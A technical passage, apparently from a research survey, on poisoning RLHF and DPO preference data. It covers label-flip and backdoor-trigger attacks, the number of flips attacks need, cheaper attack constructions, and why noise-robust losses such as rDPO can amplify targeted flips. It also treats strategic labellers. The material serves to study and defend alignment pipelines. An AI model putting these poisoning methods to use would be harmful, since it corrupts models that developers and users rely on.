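Attacks in the other domains required flipping a larger share of the labels. In a recommendation task based on Amazon ratings, flipping 1% of the labels promoted the target 60–70% of the time, and flipping 5% promoted it every time. When the reward model was linear instead of a neural network, it took 10% to succeed every time. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, flipping 5% succeeded over 60% of the time, and flipping 10% succeeded about 90% of the time. In two other robot simulations, flipping 10% succeeded just over 50% of the time. In Atari games, flipping 5% succeeded nearly 50% of the time.

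These domains differ less in the number of flipped labels than in the share. The robot datasets had only 1,250 comparisons each, so 5% was about 62 flips, and 5% of the Amazon data was 225. The language model's 90 flips fall between the two. Its share was only 0.3% partly because the dataset was large and only a few comparisons concerned the target.

### Why the shares differ

The table compares the main results for language models and also includes the DPO experiment in which Ghitu and Wicker used a trigger to make a model mention Tesla.

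| Experiment | What the attacker changes | Poisoned share | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Chosen labels | 0.3% | Reward model | Target promoted or demoted every time |
| Wu and colleagues | Chosen labels | 1% | RLHF policy | Target response picked 93% of the time |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels, at random | 0.5% | Reward model | Accuracy with trigger falls from 73% to 43% |
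| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels, at random | 5% | PPO policy | General backdoor for harmful requests |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Preference data | 0.5% | DPO policy | Harmful backdoor |
| Ghitu and Wicker | Preference data | About 10% | DPO policy | Mentions of Tesla rise by 49 points |

Promoting one response is a much narrower goal than making a model obey every harmful request, which probably explains most of the gap between 1% and 5% for policies. Which examples the attacker poisons matters a lot when the attacker can only flip labels, because a flip helps only if the example is similar to the target. The choice matters less when every poisoned prompt contains the trigger. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness instead of random ones, the attack on the reward model was slightly weaker at 0.5% and stronger at 3%.

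The shares in the table are not thresholds, except for Rando and Tramèr's 5%. Ghitu and Wicker, for example, used 10% to test a defence, not to find the smallest amount that would work.

Similar attacks on preference data include RankPoison, which changes only the labels, and Best-of-Venom, which adds new preference pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites Best-of-Venom and a 2025 benchmark, PoisonBench, as experimental evidence that RLHF on a fixed dataset is vulnerable.

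LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2 date from 2023, so the exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Ghitu and Wicker's tests are more recent, but their models had at most 4 billion parameters. None of the experiments in the table shows how much poisoned data it would take to harm a current frontier model.

They also provide no evidence about feedback from live users. Rando and Tramèr edited an existing dataset whose answers came from other models, and they warn that an attack might behave differently if the developer collected comparisons of the model's own answers during training. They expect quality control to be even harder if developers automatically train models on feedback from millions of untrusted chat users.

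### Existing defences

Wu and colleagues tested four defences that other researchers had developed for ordinary classification or regression:

- The spectral filter of Tran, Li and Madry removes outliers along the direction of greatest variance. Wu and colleagues put the winner of each comparison first, joined the two outcomes into one input and looked for unusual inputs.
- Meta-Sift also tries to identify poisoned examples and remove them before training.
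- The loss filter trains a model, removes the comparisons it fits worst and trains again. It removed 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, a number that a real defender would not know.
- ALIBI combines differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit the influence of any single label, with a Bayesian correction.

They left Meta-Sift out of the language-model experiment because it requires repeated training. They concluded that no defence, including Meta-Sift, was consistently effective. The table gives their findings for the other three defences.

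| Domain | Spectral filter | Loss filter | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No effect |
| Robot simulations | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Clear benefit in two of three, but attacks still fairly successful at 10% |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Limited, usually similar to ALIBI | Limited, but the most consistent |
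| Amazon ratings | Little effect | Little effect | At 10%, success falls from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

The spectral filter's failure is unsurprising because a flipped comparison contains the same two answers in the opposite order, so it rarely looks unusual. When only 0.3% of comparisons are false, they would also have to lie about 18 standard deviations from the honest ones to double the variance in any direction. The loss filter can fail when flipped labels form a local majority, as in the earlier spam example.

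The attacks were not designed to get past any of these defences. Adapted attacks did much more damage to the filters that Koh and colleagues tested, so ALIBI may be less effective against such attacks than its partial success here suggests.

Wu and colleagues recommend that developers collect data from many annotators, give each a small part of the work, and take a majority vote of several answers to each comparison. Suppose that 4 of 70 annotators are malicious and three random annotators judge each comparison. The malicious annotators then hold a majority on only about 0.7% of comparisons, instead of the 6% they would control if one annotator judged each, and they can't choose which comparisons those are. Using three annotators triples the cost of labelling, and it helps less with close questions, because a single malicious annotator decides the result whenever the two honest ones disagree.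 If honest people split 60–40, that happens 48% of the time.

### What one flip does to a DPO model

For simple models, one can calculate how many preference labels an attacker needs to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO with a log-linear policy. Each output a has a fixed feature vector ψ(a), of length at most 1, and the policy gives a a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(a)}$. Training changes only the weights θ.

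Let $\Delta_i = \psi(w_i) - \psi(l_i)$ be the difference in features between the winner and the loser of comparison i. The log-probabilities of the two outputs differ by $\theta\cdot\Delta_i$, because the normalizing constant cancels. The reward gap inside the DPO loss is therefore

$$z_i = \beta(\theta\cdot\Delta_i - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the difference between the log-probabilities under the reference model. The gradient of the comparison's loss, with the original label and with the flipped one, is

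$$\text{original: } -\sigma(-z_i)\,\beta\Delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{flipped: } +\sigma(z_i)\,\beta\Delta_i$$

Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by

$$\big[\sigma(z_i) + \sigma(-z_i)\big]\,\beta\Delta_i = \beta\Delta_i$$

Flipping a label changes its gradient contribution by βΔ, which does not depend on θ, so each flip has the same effect on the gradient throughout training. For example, if the model gives the original label a probability of 50% (z = 0), that label contributes half of βΔ, and the flipped label contributes the same amount in the opposite direction. If the model gives the original label a probability of about 95% (z = 3), that label contributes only 5% of βΔ, and the flipped label contributes 95% in the opposite direction.

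A minimum number of flips follows from this. Yang and colleagues add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_\mu\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_\mu$ are the weights of the reference model. The loss then has a single minimum, at the point where the gradient is zero. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at θ†, and let g† be the gradient of the clean loss there. Flipping a set F of labels achieves this exactly when

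$$g^\dagger + \beta\sum_{i\in F}\Delta_i = 0$$

No feature vector is longer than 1, so no Δ is longer than 2, and the attacker needs at least

$$|F| \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. If a gradient of length r at θ† is close enough for the attacker, the bound falls to (‖g†‖ − r)/(2β).

The bound gives the right answer for the 60–40 preference. Suppose A has the single feature +1, B has the feature −1, and the attacker wants a tie, which leaves the policy at the reference weights. Every z is then zero, so each of the 600 comparisons that A won contributes −β to the gradient, and each of the other 400 contributes +β. The total has length 200β, so the attacker needs at least 100 flips, which is exactly the number that produces a 500–500 split.

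The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons with the same split require ten times as many flips. But comparisons unrelated to the attacker's goal don't increase the number of flips required. Take the earlier example of 500 comparisons on one topic among 100,000, split 300–200, and suppose the rest have unrelated features. If the attacker leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged, the other 99,500 comparisons add nothing to g†, because clean training has already brought their combined gradient to zero. The bound is then 50 flips, or 0.05% of the dataset. The theory is therefore compatible with the small shares in the experiments, as long as most of the data have little to do with the target.

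For neural networks, flipping one label still changes the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount depends on the current parameters. The equation for θ† therefore describes only the loss near θ† and does not guarantee that training will end there. In RLHF with a linear reward model, a flip again changes the reward model's gradient by a constant amount, but its effect on the final policy depends on the second stage of training.

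### Redundant data and cheaper attacks

The bound assumes that every flip pushes the model in exactly the direction the attacker wants. Flips that push in different directions partly cancel, and the attacker then needs more of them. Let B be the length of the largest change that a single flip makes to the gradient, and let ρ measure how similar the directions of two such changes can be, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical or opposite. Yang and colleagues prove that no K flips can reach the target exactly if

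$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert^2 > B^2\big(K + \rho K(K-1)\big)$$

If ‖g†‖ = 20B, an attacker needs at least 20 flips when ρ = 1 and at least 400 when ρ = 0. But ρ is the similarity of the two most similar flips in the dataset, so a single duplicated comparison raises it to 1 and lowers the bound to 20 flips. Preference datasets that reuse the same answers many times will therefore benefit little from this certificate. The certificate also rules out only one target policy at a time.

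Yang and colleagues tested their attack algorithms on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from DistilBERT, a small language model. They picked a set of labels to flip, calculated the target those flips would produce, and checked whether the algorithms could work out which labels to flip. In one test with 50 comparisons, both algorithms found all seven flips, and the retrained policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. But each target was reachable by design, so these tests do not show how many flips an attacker who chose their own target would need.

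Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate the cheapest attack for a linear reward model with fixed features. Let $\eta_i$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer in comparison i, and let $\Delta_i$ now be the first answer's features minus the second's. The labels affect the trained model only through the sum $\sum_i \eta_i\Delta_i$, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same model. If an attack changes the probabilities by $a_i$, the cheapest attack with the same effect solves

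$$\min_{\zeta}\ \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \zeta_i\Delta_i = \sum_i a_i\Delta_i, \qquad 0 \le \eta_i+\zeta_i \le 1$$

Suppose length is the only feature. In five comparisons the preferred answer is longer by 1 unit, and in a sixth it is longer by 5. Flipping the first five labels then has the same effect as flipping the sixth. With 30,000 comparisons and 4,000 features, the equation leaves at least 26,000 independent ways to change the labels without changing the model, so an attack with fewer flips can often have the same effect. Kusaka and colleagues found that their method could greatly reduce the number of flips in existing attacks, particularly when the reward model had few features relative to the dataset's size.

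They also prove a lower bound on the cost. Let u be the part of the attack a that affects the trained model, which one gets by projecting a onto the space spanned by the features. When cost is the total change in the probabilities, the attacker must pay at least

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\max_i |u_i|}$$

In the example with six comparisons this comes to exactly 1, so one flip is the minimum. But the calculation allows fractional changes to the probabilities. When each comparison has only one label, an attacker has to make whole flips and may not be able to reach the same model with as few flips as the calculation gives.

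### Adding comparisons to a large dataset

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds new comparisons to an existing dataset of $\bar n$. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. Its theorems do not show that. The bounds that grow with $\bar n$ are upper bounds, which give a number of added comparisons that is enough for the attack. The lower bound for DPO is

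$$\hat n \;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil - \bar n$$

where ξ is a constant of about 0.28 and ε′ is the error that the attacker tolerates. The bound falls as the dataset grows. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 between the target and reference weights, and a negligible ε′, it requires 360 added comparisons if there are no clean data, and none once there are 360 clean comparisons. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous. This makes sense, because some clean datasets already favour the attacker's target.

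When the clean data conflict with the attacker's target, the number of comparisons the attacker must add grows with the dataset. If the features have length at most 1, each added comparison changes the gradient by less than 2β, so the attacker needs more than ‖g†‖/(2β) of them. For the 60–40 preference, each added answer for B changes the gradient by β at the tie, half as much as a flip. The attacker therefore has to add 200 answers to match 100 flips, or 2,000 if the dataset is ten times as large.

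Backdoors are different because clean data provide almost no evidence about a trigger that they don't contain. In a log-linear model with separate features for the trigger, flipping labels cannot plant the backdoor, because no existing comparison involves those features. An attacker who can add comparisons faces no opposing evidence about the trigger and has to overcome only the penalty λ and the behaviour that the trigger has to override. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the strength of these two and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, much as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

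Nika and colleagues' bounds also imply that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target policy moves further from the reference model. The experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since a backdoor took only 0.5% poisoned data with DPO but 5% with PPO. However, the bounds assume that the second stage of RLHF finds the best policy for the poisoned reward model, and in Rando and Tramèr's experiments that stage often failed to pick up the backdoor.

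## Do losses built for noisy preferences resist deliberate flips?

A natural way to protect DPO is to change its loss. Most proposed losses are meant for honest mistakes. They assume that labels flip at random, regardless of what is being compared, and that the developer knows or can estimate the flip rate. If that rate is below one half, the flips weaken the majority preference but don't reverse it, so the loss only has to restore the majority's strength. An attacker can choose which labels to flip, so the flips need not be random as these losses assume.

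### A loss that corrects for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded preference has the same known probability ε < ½ of being reversed. Let ℓ be the DPO loss of a comparison with its true label and ℓ′ the loss with the opposite label. The developer sees only the recorded label, and can give weight a to the loss with that label and weight b to the loss with its opposite. Averaged over the random flip, the result is

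$$(1-\varepsilon)(a\ell + b\ell') + \varepsilon(a\ell' + b\ell)$$

This equals the clean loss ℓ for every policy if (1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

rDPO uses these weights, so its loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. At a flip rate of 10%, the recorded ordering gets a weight of 1.125 and the reversed one −0.125. The true ordering then has an average weight of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and the false one 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. An older heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), instead uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the policy less confident but does not remove the bias.

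The correction adds variance. If z is the reward gap inside the DPO loss, then ℓ′ − ℓ = z, and the variance of the corrected loss for one comparison is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,z^2$$

| Flip rate | Weight of recorded ordering | Weight of reversed ordering | Variance, as a multiple of z² | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 | 1.6 times |
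| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 6 | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 | 100 times |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 | 2,500 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the variance as bounded, but they mean the variance of the loss before it is divided by 1 − 2ε. When ε is near one half, the undivided loss has little variance but also hardly any signal.

The last column of the table comes from their error guarantee. For a log-linear policy with d parameters and n comparisons that cover the features well, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimal policy π* in expected true reward by at most order

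$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ is small when the starting model's answers cover the features well and γ is a lower limit on the slope of σ. This error goes to zero as the dataset grows, which no method can promise under strong contamination. It can do so here only because random flips average out. For neural networks, the corresponding bound on the parameters' error does not go to zero.

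Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews from IMDb. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive completions of reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. They had first removed pairs with nearly equal scores, so few of the comparisons were close. After 1,000 steps, the mean score was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 with DPO on the noisy labels and 0.83 with cDPO. The same correction in a reward model raised the score of a PPO-trained policy from 0.78 to 0.94.

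Nobody knows the flip rate in real data, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four rates on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers and got the best results with 10%. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

### Losses that discount unlikely labels

DPO weights each comparison's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the current model gives the recorded label. A flipped label on an easy question therefore has a large effect, because the model gives it a low probability. The table compares several other losses that reduce this weight, with parameters chosen for illustration.

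| Loss | Gradient weight | p = 1% | p = 40% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| rDPO, ε = 10% | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | proportional to p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 (main term) | proportional to p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| FA-DPO, flip rate 10% for this pair | see below | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Sparse outliers, penalty 0.3 | smaller of 1 − p and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

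rDPO does the opposite of the other four and strengthens every recorded label, including the false ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs than DPO does. They rely on correct labels being in the majority.

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), uses distributionally robust optimization, which normally means training for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one. But its loss is

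$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\right]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss of comparison i. As *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* points out, this is a soft minimum: it gives more weight to comparisons that already have a low loss. It is a gradual version of the filter that deletes the worst-fitting examples. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* also looks at poor answers, as opposed to wrong labels. When unrefined GPT-2-large wrote some of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning on IMDb, DPO afterwards reached lower rewards, unless it moved far from the reference model.

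*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a loss designed to be redescending, meaning that an example's influence falls to zero as it becomes more extreme. It multiplies the usual weight by $p^\gamma$, so a label to which the model gives almost no probability has little effect. The paper reports that the method accurately located flipped labels in controlled tests, and that removing the labels it flagged in Anthropic's dataset improved several alignment methods.

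Fujisawa and colleagues also state that no existing DPO loss, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. This seems to conflict with the Dr. DPO loss they give. Its derivative contains the factor $p^{1/\beta'}$, which takes the influence of extreme labels to zero in the same way. Hölder-DPO has a further normalizing term, so the two methods can still behave differently.

Flip rates may also depend on the comparison, since people make more mistakes with long or confusing answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each comparison from the answers' lengths, their probability under the model and the model's reward gap. Their method, FA-DPO, alternates between fitting these rates and training the policy with the loss

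$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)p + \varepsilon_i(1-p)\big]$$

which has the gradient weight

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p+\varepsilon_i}\,(1-p)$$

The weight is zero at $\varepsilon_i$ = ½. Above that, it is negative, and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded preference. This corrects the label if the estimate of $\varepsilon_i$ is right, but introduces a false one if it is wrong. It is impossible to tell which from the labels alone. For example, if 42% of answers favour A, the clean share could be 40% with a flip rate of 10%, or 60% with a flip rate of 90%.

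Bukharin and colleagues (2024) add a separate noise term to each comparison's reward gap and assume that most of these terms are zero. With the usual penalty, which is proportional to a term's absolute size, the noise term absorbs part of any large misfit, so the comparison's gradient weight cannot exceed the penalty constant (0.3 in the table). Like Huber's compromise between the mean and the median, this limits an outlier's influence without removing it.

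### Preparing for the worst on each pair

DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, trusts the prompts and answers and prepares for the worst only in the preferences. It needs an estimate q of the share of people who prefer A, for example from several annotators. During training, it replaces q with the value least favourable to the current policy within

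$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where ρ sets the amount of caution. For a 60–40 preference and ρ = 0.1, the range runs from about 45% to 75%. It includes 50%, so the policy learns no preference at all. An attacker would have to flip 251 of 1,000 answers, instead of 101, to make the policy favour B. The price is that it also ignores honest 60–40 majorities.

This protection disappears when each pair has only one label. Then q is 0 or 1, the range shrinks to a single point and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing these labels with values slightly above 0 or slightly below 1, but that treats every comparison as equally uncertain.

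Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the UltraFeedback dataset. They write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but their figures contradict this. The table gives the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
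|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

At high noise, DPO-PRO most clearly outperforms both when 60% of the preferences are reversed. Most of the training signal is then wrong, so learning less from it does less damage.

A second experiment used Llama 3 8B to design reward functions for a maternal health phone programme. With 30% flips, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. Without flips, DPO-PRO won 35.3%, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO 55.0%. Adding noise should not nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so this looks like weak evidence of robustness.

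### When the attacker chooses the flips

The proof that rDPO is unbiased averages over what could have happened to each label. An attacker who picks a fixed set of comparisons leaves nothing to average over. Take the log-linear DPO model again, in which $\Delta_i$ is the difference in features between the true winner and loser of comparison i, and let F be the set of flipped comparisons. On a flipped pair, rDPO's gradient differs from the clean DPO gradient by $\beta\Delta_i(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and on every other pair by $-\beta\Delta_i\,\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Added up, the error is

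$$\frac{\beta}{1-2\varepsilon}\left(\sum_{i\in F}\Delta_i - \varepsilon\sum_{i}\Delta_i\right)$$

If F is a random share ε of the data, the two sums are equal on average and the error cancels. But an attacker can choose comparisons that all push the policy in one direction, so the first sum is far larger than the second. At ε = 30%, the factor in front then multiplies the remaining error by 2.5.

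The 60–40 preference gives a simple case. If a share q of the recorded answers favours A, rDPO fits a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q-\frac12}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

for A. With 20% random flips, the recorded split is about 56–44, and the formula correctly restores 60–40. If an attacker instead flips 20% of all answers from A to B, the recorded split is 40–60. DPO learns that false majority as it stands, while rDPO stretches it to 33–67. The correction can change the size of a majority but never which side has it.

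The losses that discount unlikely labels can fail in the same way as trimming by loss, because honest labels look unlikely wherever the attacker has a local majority. Dr. DPO can even exaggerate such a majority. With β′ = 1, its loss depends only on the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels. A model that can fit each question separately maximizes this average by pushing the probability of each question's majority label toward 1, however small the majority.

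Hölder-DPO's theory excludes such cases by assuming that the true model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. On a 60–40 question, the true model gives a label flipped from A to B a probability of 40%, and at that probability Hölder-DPO's weight in the table is near its maximum of 0.25.

### The losses under attack

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) compares four existing losses on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using a linear policy on top of fixed text features. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the comparisons whose flips change the gradient most, or with a targeted attack that steers training towards the opposite of the policy learned from clean labels. They ran rDPO with the true flip rate. The table gives the divergence between the trained policy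 and a DPO policy trained on clean labels, measured on sets of 100 candidate answers, where zero means the two policies are identical.

| Loss | No flips | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
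| DPO with a quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

Under random flips, rDPO worked as its theory predicts and cut divergence from the clean policy to a quarter of DPO's. Under the targeted attack, its divergence was almost four times DPO's, even though it assumed the correct flip rate. With an assumed rate of zero, rDPO would have been identical to DPO and ended up much closer to the clean policy. Dr. DPO did worse than DPO under all three kinds of flips.

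WDPO and KLDPO are designed for cases where the people who supply the training data differ from those who use the model. WDPO adds a penalty that, in this linear setting, grows with the distance from the reference model, and KLDPO gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss. Both were far more stable under attack, but they were already about 0.09 away from the clean policy with no labels flipped. A policy that ignored the labels would be stable too, with the same divergence in every column. An ordinary quadratic penalty on the distance from the reference model gave much of the same protection, which suggests that keeping the policy close to the reference model matters more here than modeling the noise.

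These rankings use one setting of each loss and, in each of the last two columns, one fixed attack. Dr. DPO might do better with a larger β′, which brings it closer to DPO. The attacker designed the targeted flips against plain DPO, so attacks adapted to WDPO or KLDPO could do more damage than the table shows. The comparison leaves out Hölder-DPO, FA-DPO, the sparse-outlier method and DPO-PRO. DPO-PRO would have matched DPO on these single labels.

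A 30% flip rate is a severe test. In a smaller experiment that used 6,000 comparisons from the same dataset and a different divergence measure, the targeted attack's effect on DPO fell from 0.110 at a 30% flip rate to 0.015 at 5%. The researchers did not test the noise-robust losses at the lower flip rates.

### An attack smaller than the noise

Estimating the flip rate does not reveal whether anyone has attacked the data, because an attacker needs only a few flips, too few to stand out from honest disagreements. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's dataset is inconsistent.

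A correction fitted to the ordinary noise can then strengthen the attack. Suppose again that 500 of 100,000 comparisons concern one topic and split 300–200 for A, and that the developer sets rDPO's flip rate to 25%. An attacker who flips 75 labels, or 0.075% of the dataset, changes the split to 225–275. DPO would then learn a 55–45 preference for B, while rDPO would learn 60–40 for B.

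## Can aggregation stop labellers from misreporting to get their way?

A hostile labeller will report anything that damages the model. A strategic labeller instead wants the model to behave as he thinks it should, and misreports only when that brings the result closer to his view. A strategyproof rule removes his reason to misreport.

Labellers can exaggerate their preferences even when each answer is only a choice between A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A in 60% of similar comparisons has a reward gap of 0.41. If he picks A 99% of the time, the fitted gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. A method that adds up people's rewards then gives him the influence of about eleven honest people with the same opinion.

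### Means and medians

In the earlier example of three labellers who wanted formality levels of 3, 5 and 8, labellers could benefit from exaggerating when their reports were averaged. On a scale from 0 to 10, if the labeller at 8 claims 10 and the labeller at 3 claims 0, the mean is 5, and none of the three can do better by changing his report. This mean happens to equal the median, but two of the three reports are false.

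The median of an odd number of reports gives nobody a reason to lie, but with an even number, the usual midpoint of the two middle reports rewards misreporting. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two voters who want 0 and 1. The midpoint is 0.5, but the first voter can move it to 0 by claiming −1. Adding one fictitious voter with a fixed position removes the incentive.

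With several dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate protects only against labellers who care about each coordinate separately. Suppose one of three labellers wants both formality and warmth at 5, but would want warmth at 7 to balance a formality of 7. The other two put formality at 7 and 8, so he cannot bring the median below 7. They put warmth at 4 and 8, so reporting his honest 5 would set warmth at 5, while claiming 7 sets it at the 7 he now prefers.

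Groups can also gain by misreporting together. Suppose three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project. Their honest reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which funds nothing and is at distance 1 from each person's ideal. If all three instead report that they want an equal split, the median is that split, which is only 0.82 from each person's ideal.

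The geometric median gives the equal split when voters are honest, but even a single voter can manipulate it. In one example by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, honesty leaves a voter with a result almost 1.15 times as far from his ideal as lying does. They prove that this ratio has no upper limit, although large gains require a very particular ideal. With many voters, the possible gain depends on how unevenly opinion spreads in different directions. Designers have few strategyproof alternatives. According to *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020), any continuous, strategyproof rule in two dimensions that treats voters alike is a coordinate-wise median, possibly with some fixed points added.

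### One strategic labeller among many

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who each answer n comparisons. Each labeller's reward for an output is a weighted sum of the output's features, and labellers may answer as if their weights were different. The developer wants to maximize the labellers' average reward.

In one of their examples, output a has features (½, ½) and output b has (¾, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second.

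| Labeller 1's reported weights | Total reported reward of a | Total reported reward of b | Output chosen | Labeller 1's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | a | 0.5 |
| False: (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | b | 0.75 |

By pretending to dislike the second feature, labeller 1 gains 0.25 and labeller 2 loses 0.5.

The damage can be far greater. Suppose 100 labellers each get a reward of about 0.01 from output a and nothing from output b, while one strategic labeller gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Output b also has a large amount of a feature nobody cares about. If the strategic labeller claims to value that feature as strongly as the model allows, b wins, and the total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. The lie succeeds because the honest labellers' preferences are weak.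 If each of them felt as strongly as the strategic labeller claims to, a would win by about 100 to 1.

### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof method has a worst case in which

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \ge \frac{k-1}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)} \le \frac1k$$

Here W is the average reward, π̂ is the trained policy and π* is the best policy. With ten labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than a tenth of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data.

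The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Suppose that a deterministic voting rule accepts any rankings and can produce at least three different winners. The theorem states that either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or the rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed voter's favourite. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Give every output its own feature, so that a labeller can attach any reward to any output.
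2. Turn each voter's ranking into rewards: 1 for his favourite, slightly less than 1 for his second choice and almost 0 for the rest.
3. A strategyproof training method applied to these rewards is also a strategyproof voting rule. It must therefore be a dictatorship or choose from at most two outputs.
4. If labeller 1 is the dictator, let him rank a₁ first and a₂ second, and let everyone else rank a₂ first and a₁ last. The method picks a₁, for a total reward of about 1, although a₂ would give almost k.
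5. If the method only ever picks one of two outputs, let everyone prefer two others. The total reward is then almost zero.

For methods that choose at random, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case in which each labeller has a different favourite and all share the same second choice. They assume that a strategyproof random method mixes dictatorships with rules limited to two outputs. This omits some strategyproof methods, such as picking a labeller at random and then tossing a coin between his top two outputs, which selects the shared second choice half the time. Moving the shared output down to, say, 100th place in each ranking, while keeping its reward close to 1 for everyone, seems to repair the proof.

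### Counting votes instead of strength

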